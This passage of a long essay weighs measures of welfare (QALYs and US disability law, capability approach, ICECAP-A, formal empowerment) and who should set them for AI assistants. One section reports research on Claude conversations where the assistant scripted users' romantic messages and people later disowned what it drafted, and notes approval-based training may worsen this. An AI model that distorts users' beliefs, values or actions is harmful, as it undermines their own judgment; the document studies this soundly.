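Connie's drug no longer scores far below Bill's. But suppose another company offers Connie a drug that would keep her alive for 20 years and let her walk again, which she would like. The new drug is worth 10 more than her present one under QALYs but only 2 more under evLYG, because evLYG ignores better health during the 16 added years. A payer that used evLYG alone would have little reason to pay extra for the new drug, and companies little reason to develop it. The Partnership to Improve Patient Care (PIPC), which campaigns against QALYs, makes the same criticism.

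The new measure also made little practical difference for one expensive drug, Spinraza. For children with spinal muscular atrophy who had no symptoms yet, ICER calculated that the drug should cost at most $130,000 in the first year by the QALY and $145,000 by the evLYG. Its price was $750,000. The Council complains that ICER didn't tell payers which figure to follow when the two differ. Showing both at least lets a reader see how much of a low score comes from the discount.

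*A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* describes another proposal, a method called GRACE, in which an improvement in health can be worth more to people whose health is poor. Under one common assumption about how people treat risk, this exactly offsets the disability discount on added life in the next period. Valuing added life equally therefore depends on an assumption that few patients could check.

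### What American law forbids

In the United States these objections have had legal force since the early 1990s. In 1989 Oregon began ranking more than 700 pairs of conditions and treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, using QALYs for part of the ranking. It planned to cover the top 587. According to the National Council on Disability, the method ranked capping a tooth above removing an appendix because many more people could benefit from caps. In 1992 the administration of George H. W. Bush rejected the plan, saying it violated the Americans with Disabilities Act by valuing disabled people's lives less. A revised version won approval the next year.

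Section 1182 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 goes further. It forbids a federally backed research institute from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what care is cost-effective, and forbids the health secretary from using one to decide coverage or payment in Medicare, which mainly serves older people. Neither ban covers Medicaid or the veterans' health service, which was consulting ICER's reports in 2019. A later law on Medicare drug prices, as quoted in a letter signed by the kidney patients' group AAKP, bars the government from using research in a way that treats prolonging a disabled person's life as less valuable.

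The Council's 2019 report urged Congress to ban QALYs in both Medicare and Medicaid. Both parties had shown some interest. The Congressional Record quotes a 2020 Democratic platform promise that nobody with a disability would lose coverage because of a QALY index. But the House passed a ban along party lines in February 2024, and the Senate didn't pass it. Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House* reports that a leading Democrat called the bill a "Trojan horse" meant to undermine the Biden administration's efforts to cut drug prices.

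Three months later the health department issued a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. The rule bars state Medicaid programmes and most hospitals from denying or limiting a service by using a measure that gives less value to extending someone's life because they are disabled. It doesn't ban the QALY by name, and it allows uses that don't restrict anyone's care.

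On August 31, 2026, the federal government joined Texas, Florida and Alaska in asking a court to strike down that rule's provisions on serving disabled people in their own communities. The National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations* (2026) condemned the move but said it didn't affect the rest of the rule, which includes the section on measures of value.

Republicans reintroduced the wider ban in June 2025 as H.R. 3864. It would cover all federal health programmes and would also cut a public health fund, which makes it harder for Democrats to support. By mid-March 2026 the bill had two cosponsors and was still in committee (U.S. Congress, 2025).

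### Who gains if the QALY goes?

Drug companies benefit when a payer can't cite a cost per QALY, because the payer then has one fewer argument for a lower price. Some of them have ties to the critics. PIPC's members when it started in 2008 included trade associations for drug and device makers as well as patient groups. In 2018 it gathered 90 organizations to oppose a plan by CVS Caremark, a drug benefit manager, to let employers drop drugs that cost more than $100,000 per QALY. Three people who work for Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells drugs for Duchenne, helped write the Duchenne study, as did two others who have consulted for the company.

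Some of the opposition comes from outside industry. The National Council on Disability is a federal agency, and staff of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network contributed to its report. Harris published his objection two decades before PIPC existed. Insurers also have a financial interest, since they save money when a QALY calculation supports a refusal.

None of this settles whether the objection is sound, since ten years at 0.6 make 6 QALYs whoever funds the critic. Funding is a reason to check things that a sponsor could influence, such as the care costs in the Duchenne model, and to look closely at the proposed remedy. A complete ban on QALYs would remove both the discount and a tool for bargaining over prices. Only the discount is unfair to disabled people, who also need health services to be able to afford their drugs. Equal weights for added years would deal with the discrimination and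 keep the bargaining tool, so a company charging $750,000 would probably find them less attractive than a ban.

### When relying on an assistant is access

A company that scores an assistant's effect on its users can repeat the mistake of rating a life from outside. Suppose it decides that heavy reliance is harmful and subtracts points from any version that people consult every day. That penalty may be fair in Ruth's case. But suppose another user, Daniel, is autistic and finds his colleagues' hints hard to read. Every evening he copies their messages into the assistant and asks what they mean. He has kept his job for a year, and he is less tired than when he had to guess. His log looks almost the same as Ruth's, so the assistant would lose points for helping him.

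Real users resemble Daniel. In a 2024 study by JiWoong Jang and colleagues, 11 autistic adults put questions about their own difficulties at work to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and to a person posing as a chatbot. They strongly preferred the real chatbot. In 2025 Buse Carik and colleagues reported on 61 online communities for neurodivergent people, such as those with autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Members used language models for help with emotions, communication, learning and work, among other things.

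A more careful definition of harmful reliance helps only partly. OpenAI's definition covers unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support. A blind woman who now photographs her letters for an assistant, instead of waiting for a neighbour to read them, has replaced real-world support. She may be delighted that her neighbour no longer sees her bank statements. To tell her case from Ruth's, OpenAI would have to ask what the assistant lets her do, what she would do without it and whether she wants to rely on it less.

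Her answers shouldn't end the inquiry. In Jang's study, participants liked the chatbot's advice, but a coach who works with autistic job-seekers thought some of it was questionable. A blind user may also not be able to tell when the assistant has misread a letter. And Barnes's case against presuming adaptation is weaker here than for disability, because a company may have designed its product to make people want it more, which is an independent reason for doubt.

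The company also has an incentive to describe every heavy user as someone who needs access. It could instead let people say what they use the assistant for, without asking for a diagnosis, and have disabled people outside the company check how it sorts the answers. Daniel's daily use would then count as a benefit only if he said it helped and the advice proved sound at work.

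## Would it be safer to measure what people are able to do and be?

An assistant that reads a blind woman's letters to her lets her do something she couldn't do alone. That benefit is separate from how she feels about the assistant and how often she opens it. The economist Amartya Sen has argued since 1979 that a measure of welfare should record benefits of this kind. His capability approach assesses a person's welfare by what she is really able to do and be.

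Measuring what people are able to do and be looks promising as a check on companies. An assistant can make someone more satisfied by lowering her expectations, but that doesn't give her any more options.

### Fasting and starving

A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well fed, holding a job or seeing friends. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning, which takes more than legal permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes someone who has the right to vote but lacks the capability, because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport.

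Sen's best-known example compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both may have eaten nothing for three days, so their nutrition is equally poor, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. A measure of functionings alone would score them the same.

An assistant's logs have this limitation too. Suppose two women each spend every evening for a month talking to a chatbot. One has friends who would visit if she called, and the other has nobody to call. Their usage is the same, and perhaps their mood is too.

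People also differ in what they can do with the same object, for reasons Sen called conversion factors. A wheelchair gets one person to work every day but does much less for someone who isn't strong enough to push it (a personal factor), who lives on the third floor without a lift (an environmental one), or whose local employers won't hire disabled people (a social one). People also differ in what they can do with an assistant. Daniel has worked with his colleagues long enough to notice when an explanation of their messages sounds wrong, but a new employee might not. A woman whose husband reads her phone can't safely ask a chatbot how to leave him. A company that reports how many people have access to its assistant isn't measuring what those people can do with it.

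Capabilities also have to be considered together. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a poor single parent who could take a job with long hours or look after her children properly, but can't do both. Counting each as a separate capability would make her life look better than it is.

### A fixed list or none

Somebody has to decide which capabilities matter. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends a list of ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She wants every country to guarantee each citizen a minimum of all ten. A government can't offset a shortfall in one with more of another, so better health care wouldn't excuse a ban on political speech. Nussbaum states the items abstractly, leaves the details to local communities,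 and regards the list as open to revision.

Sen refuses to endorse any single list of capabilities chosen by theorists without public discussion. He thinks the people concerned should choose through democratic debate, and that they can often agree on enough to act without agreeing on everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates this with four people who think a unit of literacy is worth 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 as much as a unit of health. Even without settling on one weight, all four prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health, because they all value health more.

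Sen holds that capabilities matter if people "have reason to value" them, but philosophers disagree about what that means. For Ruth, it could mean what she has concluded is valuable, what she would value after proper reflection, or what is valuable whether or not she cares about it. The second reading has the same problem as idealized preferences.

In practice, Sen has been less strict. In 1990 he helped the economist Mahbub ul Haq create the United Nations' Human Development Index, which gives equal weight to longevity, education and income. Sen thought it crude, but ul Haq persuaded him that only a single number could compete with gross domestic product for politicians' attention.

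Nussbaum's list is harder for a company to change to suit its own interests because the company didn't write it. But someone still has to choose what goes on a fixed list. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, the philosopher Alison Jaggar criticizes Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power.

Some disability scholars object to what the list implies about people who can't achieve everything on it. Nussbaum argues that a life needs all ten capabilities to be worthy of human dignity. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, argues that dignity shouldn't depend on abilities such as practical reason. Sesha may never plan her own life, but she has close relationships and loves music. Nussbaum answers that a separate, shorter list for people like Sesha would give governments an excuse to do less for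 them, and that a guardian can exercise some capabilities on a person's behalf.

If a company holds every user of its AI assistant to the same capability threshold, it may treat some disabled people's good lives as failures. But adjusting the threshold to each person means the company can set a lower one for the users who are hardest to help.

### ICECAP-A

Health economists have turned the approach into a short questionnaire for adults called ICECAP-A. Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast published it in 2012, after interviews with 36 people in Britain about what mattered in their lives. The questionnaire covers five attributes: stability (feeling settled and secure), attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy (being independent), achievement (achieving and making progress) and enjoyment.

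For each attribute, people choose one of four statements. On attachment, these range from "I can have a lot of love, friendship and support" to being unable to have any. The statements describe what people can have because they are meant to capture capability and not just functioning.

Flynn and colleagues worked out the scores in 2015 from a survey of 413 people in Britain. Each person saw sets of five imaginary answers, one per attribute, and picked the best and the worst answer in each set. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each answer was worth. A person with full capability on every attribute scores 1 and a person with none scores 0, whereas 0 on the QALY scale means "as bad as being dead". The values below are rounded.

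| | Full | Quite a lot | A little | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Attachment | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Autonomy | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Achievement | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Enjoyment | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Suppose Ruth says she can feel settled in only a few areas of her life, can have quite a lot of love and support, is completely independent, and answers "quite a lot" to the last two questions. Her score is 0.10 + 0.19 + 0.19 + 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.79. If she loses touch with her friends and her attachment falls to "a little", her score drops to 0.70. A fall from "full" to "quite a lot" would have lowered her score by only 0.04. The public cares more about raising people from the lowest levels than about moving them from good to excellent.

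Ruth may not know the right answer. She hasn't rung her friends for months. They might be delighted to hear from her, or they might have stopped expecting her to call, and she can't find out without phoning them. Researchers can usually observe functionings, but they have little evidence of options that nobody takes. ICECAP-A therefore relies on people's beliefs about their options. Those beliefs can adapt to circumstances much as preferences do, and an assistant can change them. Ruth may report fewer options than she has if the assistant tells her every night that her friends sound unsupportive, or more if she counts the assistant itself as support.

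The questions also cover each attribute separately, so the single parent could truthfully answer that she can achieve a lot and can have a lot of love, without revealing that she has to choose between them.

### When is an added option a real benefit?

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the capability approach to say when an AI system really helps someone. They represent a person's freedom as the set of lives open to her, given her resources, characteristics and society. They score each life separately on each of her goals and don't add up the scores, because some people think parts of life such as family and career can't be traded off on one scale. One life is better than another only if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one.

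Suppose Ruth cares about her friendships and her work. Without an assistant she could live a sociable life, which scores 3 for friendships and 1 for work, or an ambitious one, which scores 1 and 3. Three products change her options in different ways. (The numbers are invented.)

| Product | New life it makes possible (friendships, work) | Lives it removes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | None | Trivial, since the ambitious life is already better |
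| B | 3, 2 | None | Real help, since it improves on the sociable life |
| C | 1, 5 | The sociable life | Impermissible, since nothing left matches 3 for friendships |

Product C might be an assistant that makes her so productive that her employer expects her to work every evening. The new life it offers her has the highest total, but London and Heidari would still rule it out. They hold that nobody may take away one of a person's best available lives without leaving her another that is at least as good by her own standards. They also hold that an interaction must leave her some way to live above a basic minimum, for which they point to Nussbaum's list.

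An option that makes no difference to what a person values counts as only a weak benefit. One example is a smart speaker that lets people play music without reaching for a phone. Almost any product offers somebody a weak benefit, so showing that one exists is useless as evidence that the product helps people, though convenient for advertising it.

They allow an assistant to override a user in rare cases, such as when someone has installed software while sober to stop herself from sending messages when drunk. She chose the restriction, it is brief, and it protects her considered goals from a passing impulse. The limit Ruth might set on a Sunday for the rest of her month would fit this description reasonably well.

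London and Heidari say they don't intend their model as an automatic test, and it would be hard to use as one. Using it requires a list of the lives open to Ruth and her own scores for them. The model also treats her values as fixed, so it can't be used to decide what to do about an assistant that changes them.

### Empowerment as a number

Researchers in artificial intelligence have a related measure that doesn't depend on anyone's values. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as how much its actions can influence its future situation. They measured it in bits, where one bit is the power to decide between two outcomes.

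Suppose a person stands on a floor of square tiles and can step in four directions or stay put. If every action works reliably, her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of tiles she can reach. In the middle of a large room, she can reach 5 tiles in one step (log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits) and 13 in two (3.7 bits). From a corner, she can reach only 3 tiles in one step (1.6 bits) and 6 in two (2.6 bits). If the floor is so slippery that every step sends her somewhere at random, her empowerment is zero, because her choice doesn't affect where she ends up. The general formula, which information theorists call channel capacity, also covers partial control.

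In one of the early simulations, an agent had more empowerment near a box it could push and less near a box that wouldn't move. Later researchers asked whether an assistant could help people by raising their empowerment, without guessing their goals. In 2020 Yuqing Du and colleagues reported that an assistant trained partly to do this helped people land a simulated spacecraft.

Evan Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2025. Their coding assistant completes the predictable part of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. This is encouraging, because training an assistant on approval or use doesn't specifically reward stopping early. But the sample is small, and decisions are much easier to locate in code than in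 Ruth's love life.

The same year, Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner showed in simulated grids that an assistant that increases one person's empowerment can reduce another's. Ruth, for example, might gain more control over the relationship by sending a message that leaves the man fewer honest choices.

Sen would have a more basic objection, that some options matter more than others. The Internet Encyclopedia's article on him contrasts the choice of a tenth brand of washing powder with the option to vote, yet each adds one to a count of outcomes. He also points out that getting rid of malaria makes people freer even though it removes the option of living among malarial mosquitoes. A company could exploit this weakness of the formal measure. Suppose Ruth can bring about 16 different situations on an evening, which is 4 bits. An app adds 24 activities inside itself but takes up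 so much of her time that she loses 8 of the original 16. She now has 32 options, or 5 bits, so her empowerment has gone up although she can do only half of what she could before outside the app.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, who studied 1.5 million Claude conversations, use "disempowerment" in a different sense. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant could mislead her about whether endangered species live there, pressure her into putting jobs ahead of nature, or draft a public comment that misstates her view.

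A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is empowered in this sense, though he can reach very few tiles. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars when one has GPS, doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. The study therefore measures something close to authenticity and accuracy, and provides little information about the range of lives open to people.

The researchers mostly rated conversations for their potential to have these effects. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant chats and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Asking the assistant whether to send a message now would be a mild case of handing over actions, and leaving it many decisions in several parts of life would be a severe one. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

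Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the research:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Signs of an actual effect were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. Some users got Claude to script romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, with instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. Others sent messages Claude had drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". Anthropic stresses that users asked for this help and that Claude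 went along with it.

Since users gave the worrying conversations more thumbs-up than average, training on approval could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and used a preference model, the kind of model that supplies rewards in training, to select the best from larger and larger batches. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting from larger batches neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers by much, which suggests that the preference model was neither encouraging the behaviour nor correcting it.

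The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the assistant changed, its users changed, or different people began leaving ratings.

The study looks at one conversation at a time, which is its main limitation for measuring capability. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed marked reliance on Claude, the user's other sources of support seemed to have collapsed. A transcript can't show whether that loss led to the reliance on Claude or resulted from it.

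### Can a company count its own product?

A company that scored itself on capabilities could claim that access to its product is a capability. Ruth, for example, had nobody to talk to at ten in the evening before she had the assistant, and now she does. London and Heidari would treat access alone as a weak benefit, but the company can answer that companionship and comfort are among the things that matter most to most people.

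Ruan defines value as a counterfactual contribution to people's durable capabilities. The company may claim only what people couldn't have done anyway, and only if the gain lasts. For someone like Daniel, reliance on an assistant can be a form of access. Measuring what users can do without the product, an obvious way to apply Ruan's definition, would miss that benefit, just as measuring how far a wheelchair user can walk would miss the benefit of the wheelchair.

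It helps to compare people who have the assistant, people who have stopped using it, and similar people who never had it. The scores below are invented.

| | With the assistant | A month after stopping | Never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users like Daniel | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Users like Ruth | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

If the company compares only the first and last columns, it can report a gain of 0.15 for both Daniel and Ruth, but the middle column shows how they differ. Daniel goes back to where he would have been anyway, just as a wheelchair user can still walk as far as she could before she got the chair. Ruth ends up worse off than if she had never started, perhaps because her friends have stopped calling.

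Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found this second pattern in a trial, published in 2025, with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one. After the researchers took the chatbot away, they did 17% worse on an exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later loss. A company that measured only performance with its product would have considered both versions successful, though in this case it would also have picked the better one.

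A leaving test is feasible outside schools too. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. These people spent more time with friends and family and reported slightly higher well-being. They also knew less about the news, which shows that people can lose something valuable by leaving.

The comparison has weaknesses. Losing an ability after stopping isn't always a harm, as the GPS example shows, so researchers would still have to ask people which abilities they want to keep. It would be cruel to make a blind woman give up her assistant for a month for a study. Researchers could instead study people who stop by choice, but those people may be the ones who needed the assistant least.

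A popular product can also lower the score of people who never had it. Suppose employers begin to assume that everyone has an assistant, or Ruth's friends start taking their own troubles to chatbots and stop answering the phone. Sen would call either one a change in a social conversion factor. People without an assistant then have fewer options than before, and the company's users look better by comparison even if none of them has gained anything. To detect this loss, researchers would have to compare today's non-users with people from before the product became common.

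The philosopher John Alexander argues that it also matters whether a person's freedom depends on somebody else's goodwill. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, a disabled woman can go out whenever friends and volunteers agree to help her, but she has no guarantee that they will. Daniel is in a similar position if the company can raise the price, withdraw the model or change how it explains his colleagues' messages. London and Heidari add that relying on the system makes its faults more harmful, because a fault can now lead to someone losing his job. The company would have a better claim to count Daniel's gain in full if he could take his history to a competitor and get equally good help there.

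### Capabilities on the five tests

Sen's approach leaves open the list of capabilities, the thresholds and the weights, so a company could choose them itself. ICECAP-A removes most of these choices because its questions and values are already published. Formal empowerment lets the company define what counts as a distinct situation, and in Ruth's example changing that definition was enough to reverse the result.

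Capability scores can easily rise while use and revenue fall. The scores include options whether or not anyone takes them up, so Ruth's score improves when she learns she could ring a friend, even if she then closes the app for good.

In principle, an assistant would also find it harder to raise this measure than any other here by changing what the user wants. Persuading Ruth to want less doesn't give her a friend who would come to the hospital. In practice, though, a questionnaire records what she believes about her options, and the assistant can change those beliefs. More concrete questions would help, such as how many people she could ask for a lift at short notice. Tasks that researchers can observe, such as writing a difficult message without help, would also help.

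Ruth can correct some of this. She knows things about her friends that no log contains, and she can say that an option the company has counted for her is worthless. She can't change ICECAP-A's weights, and if the score is in bits, she can only object to the whole method.

Outsiders can ask users and non-users the ICECAP-A questions without the company's help, but they would need the company's records to find a fair sample of people who have left. Anthropic has let three outside research institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage through its privacy-preserving analysis tool, which is a real improvement on reading only what a company chooses to publish. But a leaving test has to begin when a person leaves, and usage data stops at that point.

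## Who has the standing to set the measure?

The weights in ICECAP-A and the new EQ-5D table come from members of the British public, while OpenAI set the weight on a thumbs-up in GPT-4o's training. These weights determine how much one thing matters in a person's life compared with another, so it is fair to ask what entitles anyone to set them.

Standing is a claim to make a decision that others should accept even if they would have decided differently. Being right isn't enough to give someone standing. A doctor who is right about the best treatment, for example, still needs the patient's consent.

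Authority over a welfare measure includes four powers: choosing the measure, collecting the data, auditing the result, and rejecting a product that scores badly. Different people can hold these powers, but most AI companies hold all four themselves.

### The company and the user

A company has a respectable case for setting its own measure. It knows how its product works, can spot a bad result within days, and may be sued if the product hurts someone. People can also switch to another assistant, so a company that picks a foolish measure should lose customers.

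The argument from competition works only if customers can compare measures. Companies publish very little about theirs, so Ruth can't shop for an assistant that would count her evenings as failures. A company that controls the measure also has an incentive to redefine it in its own favor, and the history of Facebook's MSI suggests that this can happen even when the original aim was sincere.

Ruth has a claim because it is her life. The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius developed this idea in 2015 for governments that want to promote well-being. They argued that a government that respects persons must not assume any theory of well-being. It should promote what each person sees as good for her, which means pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for a follower of Aristotle. They call this pragmatic subjectivism. Someone who believes in an objective list can accept it as a rule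 for governments without changing her mind about what welfare is.

On this view, what counts is a person's "personal welfare values", the values she thinks bear on how well her own life goes. These differ from mere preferences. Ruth prefers reassurance at ten in the evening, but if asked what makes her life go well, she might mention being loved and not being made a fool of. Because these values belong to the actual Ruth, she can say when somebody has got them wrong, which she couldn't do for the preferences of an imaginary, fully informed Ruth.

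One objection is that people's values can be mistaken, and that we would need a theory of welfare to know how far to trust them. Haybron and Tiberius can reply that we should follow those values out of respect, whether or not they are accurate. Ruth can say that she values honesty, but in practice somebody still has to turn that into a score. She doesn't have the data to do this, and she can't see how the assistant treats anyone else.

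### What should experts decide?

Psychologists and statisticians can tell whether a 0.1-point rise in a score is noise, and whether teenagers and pensioners understand a question in the same way. Few users could work this out, and a company that ignores their advice will often misread its results. But experts can build their own values into a measure without anyone noticing.

Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) explain in *Democratising Measurement* that well-being is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Saying that Ruth is doing well describes her life and also expresses approval of it. A scientist who defines well-being for a questionnaire is therefore making a judgment about what makes a life good.

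Alexandrova and Fabian describe three ways to handle the value judgment involved in defining well-being. Researchers can treat "well-being" as a technical term that means whatever their scale measures, make the value judgment themselves and defend it, or settle it through a legitimate political process that includes the people whose lives the research may affect. Alexandrova and Fabian accept a technical definition for highly theoretical work, and the researchers' own judgment when a finding would hold on any definition. For research close to policy, they favour the political process.

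Alexandrova and Fabian worry that a definition of well-being can be used to coerce people. Economists in Britain found that mental illness was the strongest determinant of life satisfaction, and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy as the most cost-effective policy. Such therapy can then become a condition of receiving unemployment benefits. Defenders of life satisfaction call it democratic because people judge their lives by whatever matters to them. Alexandrova and Fabian answer that nobody asked those people whether life satisfaction was a fair way to represent their well-being.

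Schroeder argues in *Which Values Should Be Built Into Economic Measures?* that whether experts should keep a value out of a measure depends on whether the people who use the measure can adjust it afterwards. His example is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which measures the health people lose to disease, injury and early death. If a car crash kills a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old in a country where people live to 80, the loss is 50 + 40 = 90 DALYs.

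A health minister who thinks a year of a young adult's life should count for more than a year of an infant's can apply that weighting herself, because the ages at which most diseases kill are well known. She would need more data to change how the DALY counts the years lost to a death. If researchers count the years that victims would actually have lived, the death of a 40-year-old woman counts for less in Kigali than in Paris, because Rwandans die younger. Christopher Murray, one of the DALY's designers, thought this was unfair and applied the same life expectancy everywhere. A minister who disagreed couldn't reverse his decision without deaths broken down by age, sex and place. Two specialists who tested the DALY's value judgments in 2004 could vary the age weights but lacked the data to vary life expectancy.

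Schroeder calls the DALY's age weights "user-assessable" and its life expectancy "fixed". He thinks that in many cases economists should leave out values that users can add later, even if the economists feel sure of them. When users can't add them, economists have a strong reason to take a position, even a controversial one, because whatever they choose will shape later decisions. Publishing several versions helps only partly. The DALY involves more than a dozen value choices, and even twelve choices with two options each would produce 4,096 versions. Most readers would look only at the headline figure.

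The same distinction applies to assistants. Readers can weight separate scores for mood, accuracy and friendship as they like. But if a company publishes only the share of conversations that its own model labelled "healthy", they can't apply a different definition without the conversations. They also can't recover individual users' scores from an average. Outsiders most need a say in choices that readers can't undo, and they need it before the company calculates the score. Schroeder leaves open who should make such choices. He mentions surveying the people affected, reasoning about which answer is right, and letting economists follow their own views, but the last option is hard to defend when the person choosing profits from the result.

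### How a charity and its clients defined thriving

Alexandrova and Fabian tested their approach with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that gives emergency grants and helps people apply for benefits. The charity wanted to know whether it was helping its clients thrive, and invited the two researchers to help define and measure thriving. They call the method coproduction because clients, staff and researchers share power over the definition. Clients know what financial hardship is like, staff know how a survey works in practice, and researchers know the theories and the statistics.

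The project began with a survey in the charity's newsletter, which asked, among other things, what people misunderstand about thriving in the respondents' circumstances. It received 1,550 responses. A working group then brought together equal numbers of people with experience of sudden financial insecurity, charity staff and academics. Each member interviewed at least one person from each of the other two groups. After 23 interviews, the academics analysed the themes and the whole working group debated them. The working group took its theory to the charity's board, then to a workshop with 12 more people who had experienced hardship, and finally asked newsletter readers to endorse it. The project paid participants from outside the university the equivalent of the London living wage and planned to credit them as co-authors.

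They produced a theory of thriving and some possible survey questions, but not a fully validated scale. Turn2us had already found existing measures unsuitable because capability surveys were too burdensome for someone desperate for money, and answers to questions about subjective well-being didn't reflect enough of the changes its help made. An AI company that adopts a respected questionnaire without consulting users could run into both problems.

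Alexandrova and Fabian admit that coproduction may not suit national statistics, which cover a much larger and more varied population. It can also turn into a box-ticking exercise, or into public relations that give an organization a false appearance of legitimacy. Lay participation may also produce measures with weaker statistical properties. But if statisticians have the last word, they may drop a question because it performs badly in statistical tests, even when patients consider the ability it covers crucial to their quality of life.

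A panel set up by an AI company would also depend on who the company invites. A panel on relationship advice should include people like Ruth, people who stopped asking, and people like Daniel, whose nightly questions help him keep his job.

### The limits of a democratic choice

Voters can remove a legislature but not a company or a panel. A legislature can also force companies to hand over data. But it works slowly, lobbyists can influence it, and it may give up a measure in exchange for something unrelated, as the British government arguably did with NICE's threshold.

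Hersch argues in *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy* that agreement on well-being is easier in public policy than in general, because the subject is narrower. This seems right for the worst harms. A hedonist and an Aristotelian can agree that an assistant shouldn't encourage someone to kill himself, even if they never agree about Ruth's case, so a legislature can forbid such encouragement without choosing a theory of welfare.

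Thoma argues in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy* that even a measure voters chose through a perfectly fair process could put the losing side at an unfair disadvantage. She imagines parents who let their children choose a holiday and give them a dossier about the options. The children first vote on what matters. One girl wants to swim, but her brothers care only about ice cream and outvote her, so the dossier covers ice cream in detail and leaves out swimming. Although the vote was fair, the girl now can't tell which destination would suit her, suggest a compromise or find an ally who likes the same place for other reasons. Thoma calls this epistemic inequality.

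Her real example is inflation. Britain's main index gives more weight to households that spend more. Suppose one household spends £4,000 a month and its prices rise by 4%, while another spends £1,000 and its prices rise by 12%. Weighted by spending, inflation is 5.6%, but if both households count equally, it is 8%. Campaigners who cared most about poorer households had no official figure for what they wanted to know, while people content with the main index did. In 2022 the Office for National Statistics announced new indices, including some that count every household equally.

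Thoma recommends publishing several measures, or a single measure whose weights people can change. New Zealand's government reports on twelve dimensions of well-being without combining them. The Better Life Index, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lets visitors set their own weights for eleven dimensions. Somebody still chooses the dimensions, and some people won't find what they care about among them. But assistants are well suited to this approach, because Ruth and Daniel could look at the same results and weight them differently.

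### What changes when a company sets the measure?

These philosophers are writing mainly about public policy. Schroeder describes an economist who gives a measure to a policymaker, who then adds her own values. In an AI company, the person who designs the measure and the person who uses it may be colleagues who both own shares in the company. Leaving a value judgment to the people who use the measure then means leaving it to product managers, whose targets may include the number of daily users.

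Companies also lack a source of legitimacy that governments have. Thoma discusses the idea that scientific advisers gain legitimacy when elected officials choose them, though she doubts that this is enough even for governments. A company's advisers lack this legitimacy because the chief executive who appoints them isn't elected.

People can leave a company more easily than a country, so a small journaling app that openly follows its founder's idea of a good life doesn't need a public vote on its measure of welfare. This argument is weaker for a service that is very large or hard to leave. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week.

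A company can also follow pragmatic subjectivism more easily than a health service can, because its assistant can serve each user by her own standards. But the inequality that worries Thoma is greater here. Ruth usually can't see any of the scores a company uses to judge her assistant, whereas everyone in Britain can see the official inflation figure, even if they would prefer another one.

### Who holds the four powers now?

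OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of outside researchers who advise the company and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI consulted some of them on which parental controls to build first and how to word messages to parents, but said it remained responsible for its own decisions. *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reported eight members at launch, including experts from Stanford and Oxford. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six members, none from either university.

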